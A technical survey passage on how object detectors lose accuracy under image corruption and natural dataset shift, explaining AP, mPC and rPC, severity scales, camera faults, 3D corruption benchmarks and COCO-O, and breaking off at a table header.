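# Object detectors under dataset shift and image corruption, and probabilistic detection as a response

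## What a detector outputs, how it is scored, and what can shift

An object detector finds the objects in an image and names the class of each. Almost all detectors today are neural networks trained on photographs in which people have drawn a labelled box around each object of interest. A detector that does well on images like its training photographs usually loses accuracy when the images differ, for example because of snow, darkness, a cheaper camera or a different city. This difference between training and use is called dataset shift. Many researchers measure the resulting loss and try to reduce it through better training. Probabilistic object detection assumes some loss will remain and adds to each detection an estimate of how uncertain its class and position are.

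### From image to boxes

For each image, a detector returns a set of detections, each with a class, a box (four numbers, such as the coordinates of two opposite corners) and a confidence between 0 and 1. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) writes this output as $\{\hat{c}_i, \hat{b}_i, \hat{p}_i\}^N$. The number of detections $N$ varies between images because the number of objects does. COCO, the field's common benchmark, is a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Its images contain seven labelled objects on average and as many as 63, according to *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020).

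Most networks produce far more boxes than there are objects, with several on the same object, so a clean-up step follows. It drops boxes classed as background, removes duplicates, and keeps the most confident of the rest (at most 100 on COCO). The usual way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression (NMS). Greedy NMS keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the most confident box still left. In a crowd, NMS may delete a correct box, because two people standing one behind the other have heavily overlapping boxes.

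### Precision, recall and average precision

Scoring starts from intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by a predicted box and a true box divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 when the boxes match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. A predicted box that is the right size and 100 pixels wide can be 33 pixels too far left and still reach an IoU of 0.5. To reach 0.95, it can be off by only about 2.5 pixels, and a box 20 pixels wide can be off by only about half a pixel.

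A detection counts as a true positive if its IoU with a true object of the same class passes a chosen threshold and no more confident detection has already claimed that object. Otherwise it is a false positive. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Take a street image with three pedestrians, A, B and C, and four detections of the class "pedestrian", matched at IoU 0.5:

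| Detection | Confidence | Lies on | IoU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | pedestrian A | 0.81 | true positive |
| 2 | 0.70 | pedestrian B | 0.44 | false positive |
| 3 | 0.50 | pedestrian C | 0.63 | true positive |
| 4 | 0.30 | a lamp post | 0 | false positive |

At a confidence threshold of 0.8, only detection 1 remains, so precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/3. At a threshold of 0.2, all four detections remain, so precision falls to 2/4 and recall rises to 2/3. Pedestrian B counts as missed at both thresholds, although a box covers a good part of her at the lower one.

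Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a confidence threshold. Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, trace it to the 2007 edition of the PASCAL VOC detection challenge. AP is the average, over a series of recall levels, of the highest precision the detector reaches at each level or beyond. In the example, that precision is 1 for recall up to 1/3, then 2/3 for recall up to 2/3 (two of the first three detections are right), and 0 above that, because no threshold recovers pedestrian B. The average over 101 evenly spaced recall levels is 0.55. Averaging AP over all classes gives mean average precision (mAP).

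COCO adds one more average. Its scoring code, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In the example, detection 3 fails from 0.65 upwards, which leaves an AP of 0.34, and from 0.85 nothing passes. The mean over the ten thresholds is 0.30, for a detector that found two pedestrians out of three. COCO users call this final figure simply AP, and write AP50 for the score at IoU 0.5 alone. The difference matters when reading results. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, list the same detector design at 80.5 on PASCAL VOC and 36.3 on COCO, but the first number is AP50 and the second is the stricter average. (Papers commonly multiply AP by 100.)

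AP also does not measure some errors that matter in later sections. Deleting detection 4 from the example would leave AP unchanged, because false positives with lower confidence than the last true positive do not affect it. Oksuz and colleagues make a related criticism, that AP favours detectors that return many low-confidence boxes. Halving every confidence would also leave AP unchanged, because AP depends only on the order of the confidences. A detector's confidences can therefore drift far from how often it is right (a failure of calibration) while its AP stays the same.

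### Parts and families of detectors

*YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) divides a detector into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone is a large network, usually trained beforehand to classify images, that turns pixels into grids of numerical features. Deeper layers produce coarser grids. One cell of the last grid typically covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a distant pedestrian may fill less than a cell. The neck combines grids from several depths to give the head both fine detail and broader context. The head outputs classes and boxes.

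Detectors fall into three families, which differ mainly in how the head produces boxes. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet and the YOLO series skip the proposals and predict classes and box corrections at a dense grid of positions. The standard versions of both designs depend on NMS.

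Carion and colleagues' DETR belongs to the third family and builds on the transformer, a network in which each element of the input can use information from every other. It converts each of a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, into either a class with a box or "no object". During training, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of predictions and true objects with the smallest total mismatch, and DETR learns to output "no object" for every unpaired prediction. Because training treats a second box on the same object as an error, DETR needs no NMS. On COCO it matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN overall, doing better on large objects and worse on small ones.

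### What can shift

Dataset shift is any change in the joint distribution of images $x$ and their labels $y$ between training and use, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new data, gives essentially this definition. The definition covers changes with quite different consequences.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, meaning that the appearance of the images changes but their correct labels do not. The standard cases are night, fog and a new camera. For example, a car should be labelled a car even at dusk. The assumption can fail in extreme conditions, such as fog that hides a car completely. Oksuz and colleagues therefore let a detector decline an image without penalty at the highest severity of artificial degradation in their tests, because the image may no longer hold enough information.

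Class frequencies may also change, so that $P(y)$ shifts while the appearance of each class stays the same. Suppose a detector returns 90 correct pedestrian detections and 10 false ones, all lamp posts, on a set of city images. Its precision is 0.90. On a set of country-road images with a tenth as many pedestrians and the same number of lamp posts, it returns 9 correct detections and 10 false ones. Precision drops to 0.47, even though the detector finds the same fraction of pedestrians and mistakes the same fraction of lamp posts for them.

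Labelling rules also differ between datasets, which changes $P(y \mid x)$ itself and is called concept shift. *ParisLuco3D* (2023), which presents a driving dataset recorded with laser scanners, reports that the Waymo dataset has a single class "Vehicle" where others separate cars, trucks and buses, and that bike lanes count as road in one dataset and as sidewalk in another. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) points out that conventions for drawing the boxes vary too. No detector can be robust to arbitrary changes in labelling rules, because the image does not show which rule the annotators followed.

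Changing the labels can change scores greatly. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked annotators to relabel four datasets and mark every visible object, then scored the same detectors on the same images under both sets of labels. On COCO, Faster R-CNN fell from 47.1 to 43.1 AP. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the one-stage detector YOLOv8-L fell from 74.7 to 26.7. KITTI's original labels exempt some regions from scoring and the new ones cover them, so much of that drop comes from the changed scoring rule rather than from corrected mistakes. They report that the ranking of detectors stayed largely stable, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO, which detects whatever classes a text prompt names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook the models trained on KITTI's original labels. When a detector scores worse on a second dataset, part of the drop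 may therefore come from how the images were labeled rather than from conditions such as rain or darkness.

Papers use "label shift" to mean different things. It means changed class frequencies in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), changed labelling rules in *ParisLuco3D*, and the appearance of new classes in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

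### Corruption, natural shift and unknown classes

Tests of detectors use three kinds of shifted images. Corrupted images are degraded by noise, blur, compression or similar effects, which software usually adds to existing test images. The labels carry over from the clean versions, so labelling rules and class frequencies stay fixed and any drop in performance comes from the change in appearance. Naturally shifted images contain the same classes but were collected in different weather, at night, in another place or in another style. They are closer to what a detector will encounter in use, but the results are harder to interpret because class frequencies and labelling habits tend to change too. Unknown-class images contain none of the classes in the training labels.

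A detector should keep finding its objects under corruption or natural shift, but any detection on an image containing only unknown classes is false. Papers nevertheless use "out-of-distribution" for both natural shift and unknown classes. In the literature that Yang and colleagues survey, the phrase mostly refers to new classes, while another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), applies it to any difference between training and test data. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* and warn that readers may mistake progress on one for progress on all. Good "out-of-distribution" results may show that a detector still finds cars in the rain, or only that it detects nothing in pictures of house numbers.

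The phrase has hardly any meaning for single detections. An ordinary training photograph contains many objects outside the class list, which annotators left unlabelled and training treated as background. If a detector then puts a box on one of these, such as a wheelbarrow, it is unclear whether the box marks an unknown object or background. Oksuz and colleagues therefore apply the phrase only to whole images.

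### Why shift is harder to judge in detection than in classification

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so its error rate has the same denominator before and after a shift. A detector can fail by giving no answer for an object, which leaves no confidence score to inspect, whereas a wrong label comes with one. In an example from Michaelis and colleagues, Faster R-CNN labels a dragon as a bird in the clean image and misses it entirely once they add snow.

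Boxes can also be partly right. If blur lowers a box's IoU from 0.52 to 0.48, AP50 counts it as a complete failure, although the change might hardly affect a braking system. And because the number of outputs varies, metrics computed only on the returned detections can improve as the detector gets worse. If snow removes detections 2, 3 and 4 in the table above, precision at the 0.2 threshold rises from 1/2 to 1, while recall falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Any measure of confidence or box quality that leaves out missed objects can mislead in the same way.

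### Two sources of uncertainty, and what a probabilistic detector adds

Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, separate two reasons for a detector to be uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data: a camera at night records too little light to show exactly where a dark coat ends. More training images would not bring the edge back. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when a detector trained in Western Europe meets a motorized tricycle, and suitable training images would reduce it. With $W$ for the network's weights and $D$ for the training data, both enter the prediction

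$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW .$$

The first factor in the integral describes the noise that would remain even if the weights were known, and the second describes the uncertainty about the weights that remains given the training data. Networks have millions of weights, so practical methods approximate the integral. Shift can raise both kinds of uncertainty at once. For example, a night image is noisy, and it also differs from the training images if the detector was trained only on daytime scenes.

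An ordinary detector gives a confidence score for the class but no measure of uncertainty about the box. A probabilistic detector, as Hall and colleagues define the task, returns a probability for every known class and a Gaussian distribution for the position of each of two opposite corners of the box. For a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car, it might give 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "cyclist", and locate the head to within 3 pixels but the feet only to within 20. A robot can combine this output with data from its other sensors, weighting each by its stated precision, or keep a greater distance where the box is uncertain. AP does not measure whether the stated spreads are accurate, so Hall and colleagues proposed their own score, probability-based detection quality (PDQ). The detector returns distributions only for objects it detects, so they give no warning of a pedestrian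 it misses in the snow.

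## Measuring the loss under synthetic corruption

Testers measure how much accuracy a detector loses under corruption by degrading the images in a labelled test set with software and scoring the detector again against the original labels. Michaelis and colleagues established the usual method in 2019. They took fifteen corruptions that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had written for testing image classifiers and adapted the code to images of any size and shape.

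### The standard test

The corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise imitates the grain of a picture taken in too little light. Impulse noise gives scattered pixels wrong values, and the elastic transform stretches and squeezes regions of the image. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 degraded copies of a test set. For COCO's 5,000 validation images, the detector must therefore run on 375,000 images. Michaelis and colleagues made these copies for PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes (street scenes recorded in clear weather), and named the results PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

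Developers may not train detectors on the benchmark's fifteen corruptions. Earlier experiments with image classifiers had found that training on one type of corruption does not help with other types, so a detector trained on the test corruptions could score well and still be unprepared for others. Michaelis and colleagues set aside four further corruptions for developers to use when choosing between designs: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (drops on the lens) and saturation. These are not completely separate from the test corruptions, because Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur, one of the fifteen, and tuning a detector on the first more or less tunes it on the second.

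### Mean and relative performance under corruption

Two numbers summarise the 75 scores. Mean performance under corruption is their average,

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\,\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s},$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's AP on the copy with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Relative performance under corruption divides this by the AP on the clean images:

$$\text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

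The table lists some of the 2019 baselines and adds the difference between clean AP and mPC. ResNet-50 is a mid-sized backbone, and the two ResNeXt-101 versions are larger. Cascade R-CNN is a variant of Faster R-CNN that refines its boxes in several rounds.

| Test set | Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (AP50) | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60.4% |
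| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| COCO | RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| COCO | Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33.4% |

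Averaged over all corruptions, a standard 2019 detector kept about half of its accuracy on COCO and a third on Cityscapes. Clean AP is almost the same on the two sets (36.3 and 36.4), so these fractions can be compared directly. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason for its larger drop. The 60.4% kept on PASCAL VOC is not comparable because it is based on AP50, a more lenient metric.

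rPC can mislead when two detectors differ in clean accuracy. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101-64x4d raises Faster R-CNN's clean AP from 36.3 to 41.3 and its mPC from 18.2 to 23.4. Both versions lose about 18 points, yet rPC rises from 50.2% to 56.6%. The reason is arithmetic. If corruption costs a fixed number of points $L$, then

$$\text{rPC} = 1 - \frac{L}{P_{\text{clean}}},$$

which grows with clean AP even though the detector copes no better with corruption. A detector with a clean AP of 60 and the same 18-point loss would reach 70%.

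rPC can also rise when a detector gets worse. When Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN only on COCO images repainted in the style of artworks, rPC rose to 65.6%, but clean AP fell to 21.5 and mPC to 14.1, so the detector was less accurate on both clean and corrupted images than one trained on the original images. For this sort of reason, they rank detectors by mPC and ask for clean AP and rPC to be reported alongside it. mPC has the opposite weakness, because it tends to rise with any improvement on clean images.

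The most informative comparison is between detectors with nearly equal clean AP. Cascade R-CNN with ResNet-50 reaches 40.4 and Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt-101-32x4d reaches 40.1, but under corruption the first falls to 20.1 and the second only to 22.3. Here both summary numbers agree, and the 2.2 points between the two detectors are not an effect of different starting points. (Why the larger backbone helps is a matter for the section on training.)

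### What the averages leave out

mPC gives all fifteen corruptions the same weight, however often they occur in use. A change to the detector that adds 15 points under the three kinds of noise and nothing elsewhere raises mPC by 3 points. So does a change that adds 3 points under every corruption. The owner of a fixed surveillance camera, which will hardly ever produce zoom blur, learns more from the separate values of $P_{c,s}$ for the conditions that the camera does meet.

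Like AP, mPC does not change when all confidences fall in proportion. If fog cuts every confidence to a third, a pedestrian detected at 0.6 drops to 0.2, and a braking system that ignores detections below 0.3 loses the pedestrian while the score stays the same. The loss at the threshold in use can therefore be larger than the loss measured by mPC, so a tester who knows that threshold should also report precision and recall there.

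Papers have also used the term mPC and the name COCO-C for different things. *WiSE-OD* (2025), which applies the test to infrared images, reports mPC at a single severity instead of averaging over five, and uses level 5 for the dataset LLVIP-C but level 2 for FLIR-C. Oksuz and colleagues built their COCO-C with largely the same corruptions as Michaelis and colleagues but gave each image only one corruption at one severity. This takes one pass through the test set, where the full procedure takes 75. It also changes what AP measures, because detections from mildly and severely degraded images are now ranked together. If a detector stays overconfident on severely degraded images, it will rank false boxes from them above correct ones from clear images, which lowers its AP. The full procedure cannot show this fault because it never compares confidences across severities. At least two other datasets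 called COCO-C use entirely different corruptions.

### What a severity level means

Averages over severities 1 to 5 are harder to interpret because the same level, such as level 3, does more damage in some corruptions than in others. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They used three measures to compare degraded COCO images with the originals, and averaged the results over the images for each corruption and level.

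The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared difference (MSE) between the pixel values. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

in decibels (dB). A higher value means a smaller change, and 3 dB less means about twice the squared error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart their features lie, so a higher LPIPS means a larger change. Some of the values for the standard corruptions:

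| Corruption | PSNR in dB at levels 1 / 3 / 5 | LPIPS at levels 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 / 15.8 / 10.6 | 0.33 / 0.51 / 0.66 |
| Impulse noise | 20.0 / 15.2 / 10.4 | 0.31 / 0.49 / 0.66 |
| Fog | 13.9 / 12.3 / 11.8 | 0.21 / 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Frost | 12.4 / 9.7 / 9.8 | 0.25 / 0.39 / 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 / 26.7 / 24.4 | 0.22 / 0.29 / 0.42 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 / 18.7 / 18.2 | 0.42 / 0.21 / 0.40 |

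By PSNR, JPEG compression at its strongest level changes the image less than Gaussian noise does at its weakest. Fog is already strong at level 1, and its PSNR falls by only 2 dB over the whole severity range, compared with nearly 12 dB for Gaussian noise. The elastic transform is milder at level 3 than at level 1 by SSIM, LPIPS and squared error, which is about 2.7 times as large at level 1. A curve of AP against severity for this corruption may therefore rise in the middle because of the corruption itself, so the rise is not evidence about the detector.

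The elastic transform has a second fault. The software distorts the image but leaves the labelled boxes where they were. If it moves a pedestrian 20 pixels wide three pixels to the right, a perfect box around her new position overlaps the old label by 17 pixels out of 23. That is an IoU of 0.74, which fails five of COCO's ten thresholds. For an object 100 pixels wide, the same displacement gives an IoU of 0.94. Becker and colleagues warn that the measured loss mixes the detector's errors with this mismatch. Since the elastic transform is one of the fifteen corruptions in mPC, the mismatch affects a small part of every published mPC, and it affects datasets with small objects most.

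Differences between software libraries are larger still. Becker and colleagues also measured 24 distortions from image-quality research, whose levels are meant to look evenly spaced to a human viewer. At level 1, "Gaussian blur" has a PSNR of 27.5 dB in the corruption benchmark but causes no measurable change in the image-quality set. At level 5, the two are about equally strong. Some entries look like coding or measurement errors. Five of the 24 distortions show no change at any level, and a linear contrast change jumps from 0.9 dB at level 2 to 37.4 dB at level 3, then returns to 0.9 dB at level 4. Becker and colleagues find that the image-quality distortions generally reduce a detector's accuracy less than the standard corruptions do, and attribute this to the distortions' gentler purpose. If some distortions leave the image unchanged, that would also explain part of the difference.

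### Damage to pixels and damage to detection

Setting every corruption to the same PSNR would not repair the severity scale, because Michaelis and colleagues found that it would not equalise the difficulty for a detector. On PASCAL-C they compared how much each corruption changes the pixels with how much accuracy Faster R-CNN keeps, and the detector kept slightly *more* of its accuracy under corruptions that changed the pixels more ($r = 0.45$). SSIM correlated with retained accuracy in the expected direction, but hardly more strongly ($r = 0.48$). With only fifteen corruption types, correlations of this size could well be chance, so neither measure can be relied on to predict the loss.

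Fog and impulse noise show why. Fog shifts nearly every pixel towards grey, which produces a large squared error but leaves the outline of a car in place. Impulse noise replaces only scattered pixels, so the total error is smaller, but the false edges around each altered pixel disturb the small-scale patterns from which the network builds its features, and accuracy drops sharply. LPIPS rates impulse noise as stronger than fog (0.49 against 0.31 at level 3), which matches their effect on the detector's accuracy, while PSNR rates fog as stronger. This is only one pair, and Becker and colleagues state that they use the three measures to describe the images, not to predict difficulty.

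Their remedy is to keep the five levels of each corruption unchanged, so that new results remain comparable with old ones, and to print the measured strength beside each level. Readers can then see that two corruptions differ in strength before concluding that a detector is "weak against frost".

*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also points out that testing at five fixed levels doesn't show how a detector performs between or beyond them. Becker and colleagues observe that some models hold up over the whole standard range and then fail abruptly past level 5, which mPC does not reveal. They tried to extend the scale, but much of the software has no setting above level 5. Applying a corruption twice makes it stronger, but this departs from the standard test.

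### Detectors of the 2020s

Becker and colleagues turned their measurements into a new test, COCO-Degradation. It alters COCO's validation images with the 19 corruptions of the 2019 software (the fifteen plus the four for validation), the 24 image-quality distortions, and 16 camera and system faults. They ran it on YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11, all released in 2024, and on RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector that, like DETR, needs no NMS.

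*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) ran the same four models on COCO images with mixed corruptions and found that all four still lose accuracy in much the same way, declining steadily with each step in severity. The standard corruptions caused larger drops than image-quality distortions did. Becker and colleagues plot the drop for each corruption and level but do not report an mPC, so their results do not show how many of the 18 points lost in 2019 newer designs have recovered. They present the runs as a check that the pattern holds across architectures and caution against using the results to rank the detectors.

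Rankings of detector families vary between benchmarks. In the 2019 baselines, the one-stage RetinaNet and the two-stage Faster R-CNN with the same backbone differ by a tenth of a percentage point in rPC. *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (2024), which tests the detection of other aircraft in flight, reports that YOLO models hold up best and that Faster R-CNN and transformer detectors are extremely vulnerable. On COCO, however, three YOLO models and the transformer detector RT-DETR decline almost identically. A developer who chooses a family based on someone else's corruption benchmark is relying on a result that may apply only to that benchmark's images. The order of difficulty among corruptions also changes in infrared. *WiSE-OD* finds that noise is especially harmful on FLIR-C, whose original images are already of low quality,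 and that detectors are more sensitive to contrast changes because infrared images have little contrast to lose.

### Faults inside the camera

The standard corruptions alter the finished picture, but in a real camera faults can arise at every stage of producing it. Light passes through the optics to a sensor, an image signal processor turns the sensor's readings into a colour picture, and a circuit board passes the picture on. Faults that look alike may come from different stages. Blur, for example, can come from a badly focused lens, movement during the exposure, or a processor that smooths too much. Defocus varies with an object's distance and motion blur with its speed, while a smoothing processor usually affects the whole picture equally. Becker and colleagues therefore label every corruption by both the stage where it arises and how it looks, and note that a detector which tolerates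 the benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail under real defocus or motion.

The 16 camera and system faults come from a 2024 benchmark. Five affect the camera itself: fog, an obstructed lens, a damaged focus motor and damage to two kinds of sensor. Eight affect the image signal processor, including wrong white balance, wrong gamma (the curve that maps measured light to brightness) and a failure to correct dead pixels. The other three are circuit board faults in synchronisation, memory and data transfer. The benchmark tested twelve one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors on corrupted versions of COCO and the driving dataset BDD100K. Faults that change colours were particularly harmful, and a high mAP on clean images did not guarantee small losses under corruption. One-stage and two-stage detectors were more likely than transformers to miss objects, but the paper still recommended one-stage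 detectors for use across varied settings.

Becker and colleagues found that some of these faults make YOLOv10 fail abruptly, whereas standard corruptions such as blur or noise cause a gradual decline. For example, a transfer error that scrambles part of the image makes the detector miss a car inside that part but does not affect its detection of a car outside it. The severity levels are as irregular here as elsewhere. The gamma fault is much stronger at level 1 (14.5 dB) than at level 2 (29.8 dB), and the white-balance fault barely grows over its five levels (from 29.9 to 27.3 dB).

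An older experiment, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), had similar results. It simulated several failures of the camera and its processor. Detectors tolerated banding (stripes across the image), and some handled unsharpened images. Some could not process images at all without demosaicing, the step that reconstructs full colour from a sensor whose pixels each record one colour. The failures degraded every detector's performance to a relevant degree, and no detector was clearly more robust than the rest.

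RAW-Bench, the benchmark in *RAW-Adapter* (2025), applies changes in light, weather, blur, sensor noise and colour response to the sensor's raw data, whereas most earlier benchmarks degrade the finished picture. This matters because the image processor can change the corruption before it reaches the detector. It may remove some of the noise, smear the rest over neighbouring pixels and sharpen the result, so a noisy exposure ends up looking different from a clean picture with noise added afterwards. The approach needs datasets that keep the raw data, which COCO does not, and by design it leaves out faults of the processor itself.

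Nearly all of these tests apply a single corruption to each image. A photo taken in the rain at night through a dirty lens and then compressed has several. The order of corruptions matters because blurring a noisy image smooths the noise away, while noise added after blurring stays sharp. Becker and colleagues describe how to apply corruptions in sequence but use single corruptions in their main results.

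### Cameras and lidar in three dimensions

Self-driving cars need to know where an object is in space. A 3D detector outputs a box with a position, size and heading in the world, and many such detectors take in lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. This brings new ways for the input to degrade. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, define 27 corruptions at five severities:

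- four kinds of weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight;
- ten sensor faults, seven for lidar (such as missing points or a narrowed field of view) and three kinds of camera noise;
- three effects of motion: fast-moving objects, motion blur, and errors in the correction that lidar needs because the car moves during each scan;
- eight changes to individual objects, such as shearing, rotation or the loss of some of their points;
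- two failures of alignment, in which camera and lidar disagree about position or time.

They applied these to the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo and tested 24 detectors, with eleven on KITTI-C, ten on nuScenes-C and three on Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions, because KITTI's labels cover only the area in front of the car and the dataset lacks the timing and position data that some corruptions require. Their average, $\text{AP}_{\text{cor}}$, has the same form as mPC, and their relative corruption error equals $1 - \text{rPC}$.

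The averages in their tables do not permit a direct comparison between sensors, as they point out themselves. A detector that uses only lidar skips the tests with camera noise, and a camera-only detector skips those with missing lidar points. Eight corruptions, however, affect both sensors: the four kinds of weather, moving objects, shearing, scaling and rotation. Averaging Dong and colleagues' results over these eight alone gives a fairer comparison. The table does this for the detector with the highest clean score of each kind. (KITTI-C scores are AP for cars at moderate difficulty. nuScenes-C scores are mAP over ten classes, which nuScenes calculates from the distance between box centres and not from IoU.)

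| Benchmark | Detector | Input | Clean | Mean over the eight | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C | PV-RCNN | lidar | 84.4 | 65.3 | 77% |
| KITTI-C | Focals Conv | lidar and camera | 85.9 | 55.5 | 65% |
| KITTI-C | ImVoxelNet | camera | 11.5 | 2.9 | 25% |
| nuScenes-C | CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 51.2 | 86% |
| nuScenes-C | BEVFusion | lidar and camera | 68.5 | 61.2 | 89% |
| nuScenes-C | BEVFormer | camera | 41.7 | 25.2 | 61% |

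Camera-only detectors lose the most accuracy on both benchmarks. On nuScenes-C, BEVFormer's mAP falls from 41.7 to 5.7 in snow. Dong and colleagues conclude that reliable 3D detection needs lidar or much more robust camera-only detectors.

Dong and colleagues' finding that detectors with both lidar and camera are more robust holds on nuScenes-C, but not always on KITTI-C. When corruption affects both sensors in KITTI-C, the lidar-only PV-RCNN keeps more of its accuracy than Focals Conv, which uses both. In snow, for example, PV-RCNN scores 52.4 AP and Focals Conv 34.8. A second sensor helps when it is still intact. With Gaussian noise on the lidar points alone, Focals Conv scores 82.1 AP and PV-RCNN 65.1. When both inputs degrade, errors from the camera can make a detector less accurate than it would be with lidar alone. Dong and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to both inputs of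 Focals Conv, which then did worse than lidar-only detectors.

Detectors that combine camera and lidar show a similar trade-off. On nuScenes-C, camera noise lowers FUTR3D's performance by an average of 12.9% and TransFusion's by 2.5%. But when errors in motion correction distort the lidar points, FUTR3D still reaches 31.9 mAP and TransFusion only 9.0. Each detector is weak against corruption of the sensor it relies on most. Motion-correction errors and a narrowed field of view were the most damaging corruptions on nuScenes-C, and no test made for photographs includes them.

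Weather corruptions reduced detectors' performance far less on nuScenes-C than on KITTI-C. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on nuScenes, which includes recordings in rain, had prepared the detectors for such weather. If so, a small loss under synthetic rain may reflect rain in the training data rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar weather. They also report that detectors' results in synthetic weather agree with results on real recordings in bad weather. This supports the use of synthetic weather in the test, but not the other corruptions for which they had no real recordings to compare.

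Later work continues to use these benchmarks and has added others, such as *MultiCorrupt* (2024), which degrades nuScenes recordings to test the combination of lidar and camera. The newer scores need to be read as carefully as those on COCO-C. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) evaluates on KITTI-C but uses only rain, fog and strong sunlight. The choice is sensible for a method aimed at bad weather, but the resulting average leaves out snow and shearing, which are among the hardest corruptions in Dong and colleagues' tables.

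Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, report that their detector RoboDistill reaches 86.7 AP for cars in fog and snow on KITTI-C, against 62.6 for an earlier detector, LoGoNet. RoboDistill takes its image features from the Segment Anything Model, a large network trained to outline objects in photographs. Song and colleagues first train this network further on driving images from datasets that include KITTI and nuScenes. They corrupt an image, hide parts of it, and have the network reconstruct the clean original. The corruptions include every type defined in the benchmark of Dong and colleagues, at severities from 1 to 5. The 2019 rule would disqualify the result, because the test corruptions are no longer new to the detector. RoboDistill's 24-point lead may owe something to its design, but part of it may come from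 training on the test corruptions. Only a test on corruptions left out of the training could separate the two effects.

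## Measuring the loss on naturally shifted images

To measure the loss under natural shift, testers collect images that already differ from the training photographs, label them with the same classes, and run the detector on them without retraining it. This takes more work than corrupting an existing test set because people must draw new boxes for every image. The images also have no clean versions for comparison.

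### COCO-O: six kinds of shift for one list of classes

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides such a test for detectors trained on COCO. It covers six kinds of image, or domains, ordered by how much of an object's colour, texture and shape they preserve. Weather images, which show rain, snow or fog, preserve most of it. Paintings change the style, and "handmake" images, which show origami, toys and sculptures, change the material. Cartoons keep rough shapes and colours, tattoos often lose the colour too, and sketches keep only lines.

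They then searched the web for each domain combined with COCO class names. A search for "cartoon + dog" mostly returns images of a single, centered dog, which is easy to locate, so they added more classes, as in "cartoon + dog + car". They controlled how many images each search contributed to keep the classes balanced, and tried several search engines for rare combinations such as "fog + bowl + tv". The final set has 6,782 images and 26,624 boxes in COCO's 80 classes.

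| Domain | Images | Boxes | Faster R-CNN (37.4 AP on COCO) | DETR (42.0 AP on COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
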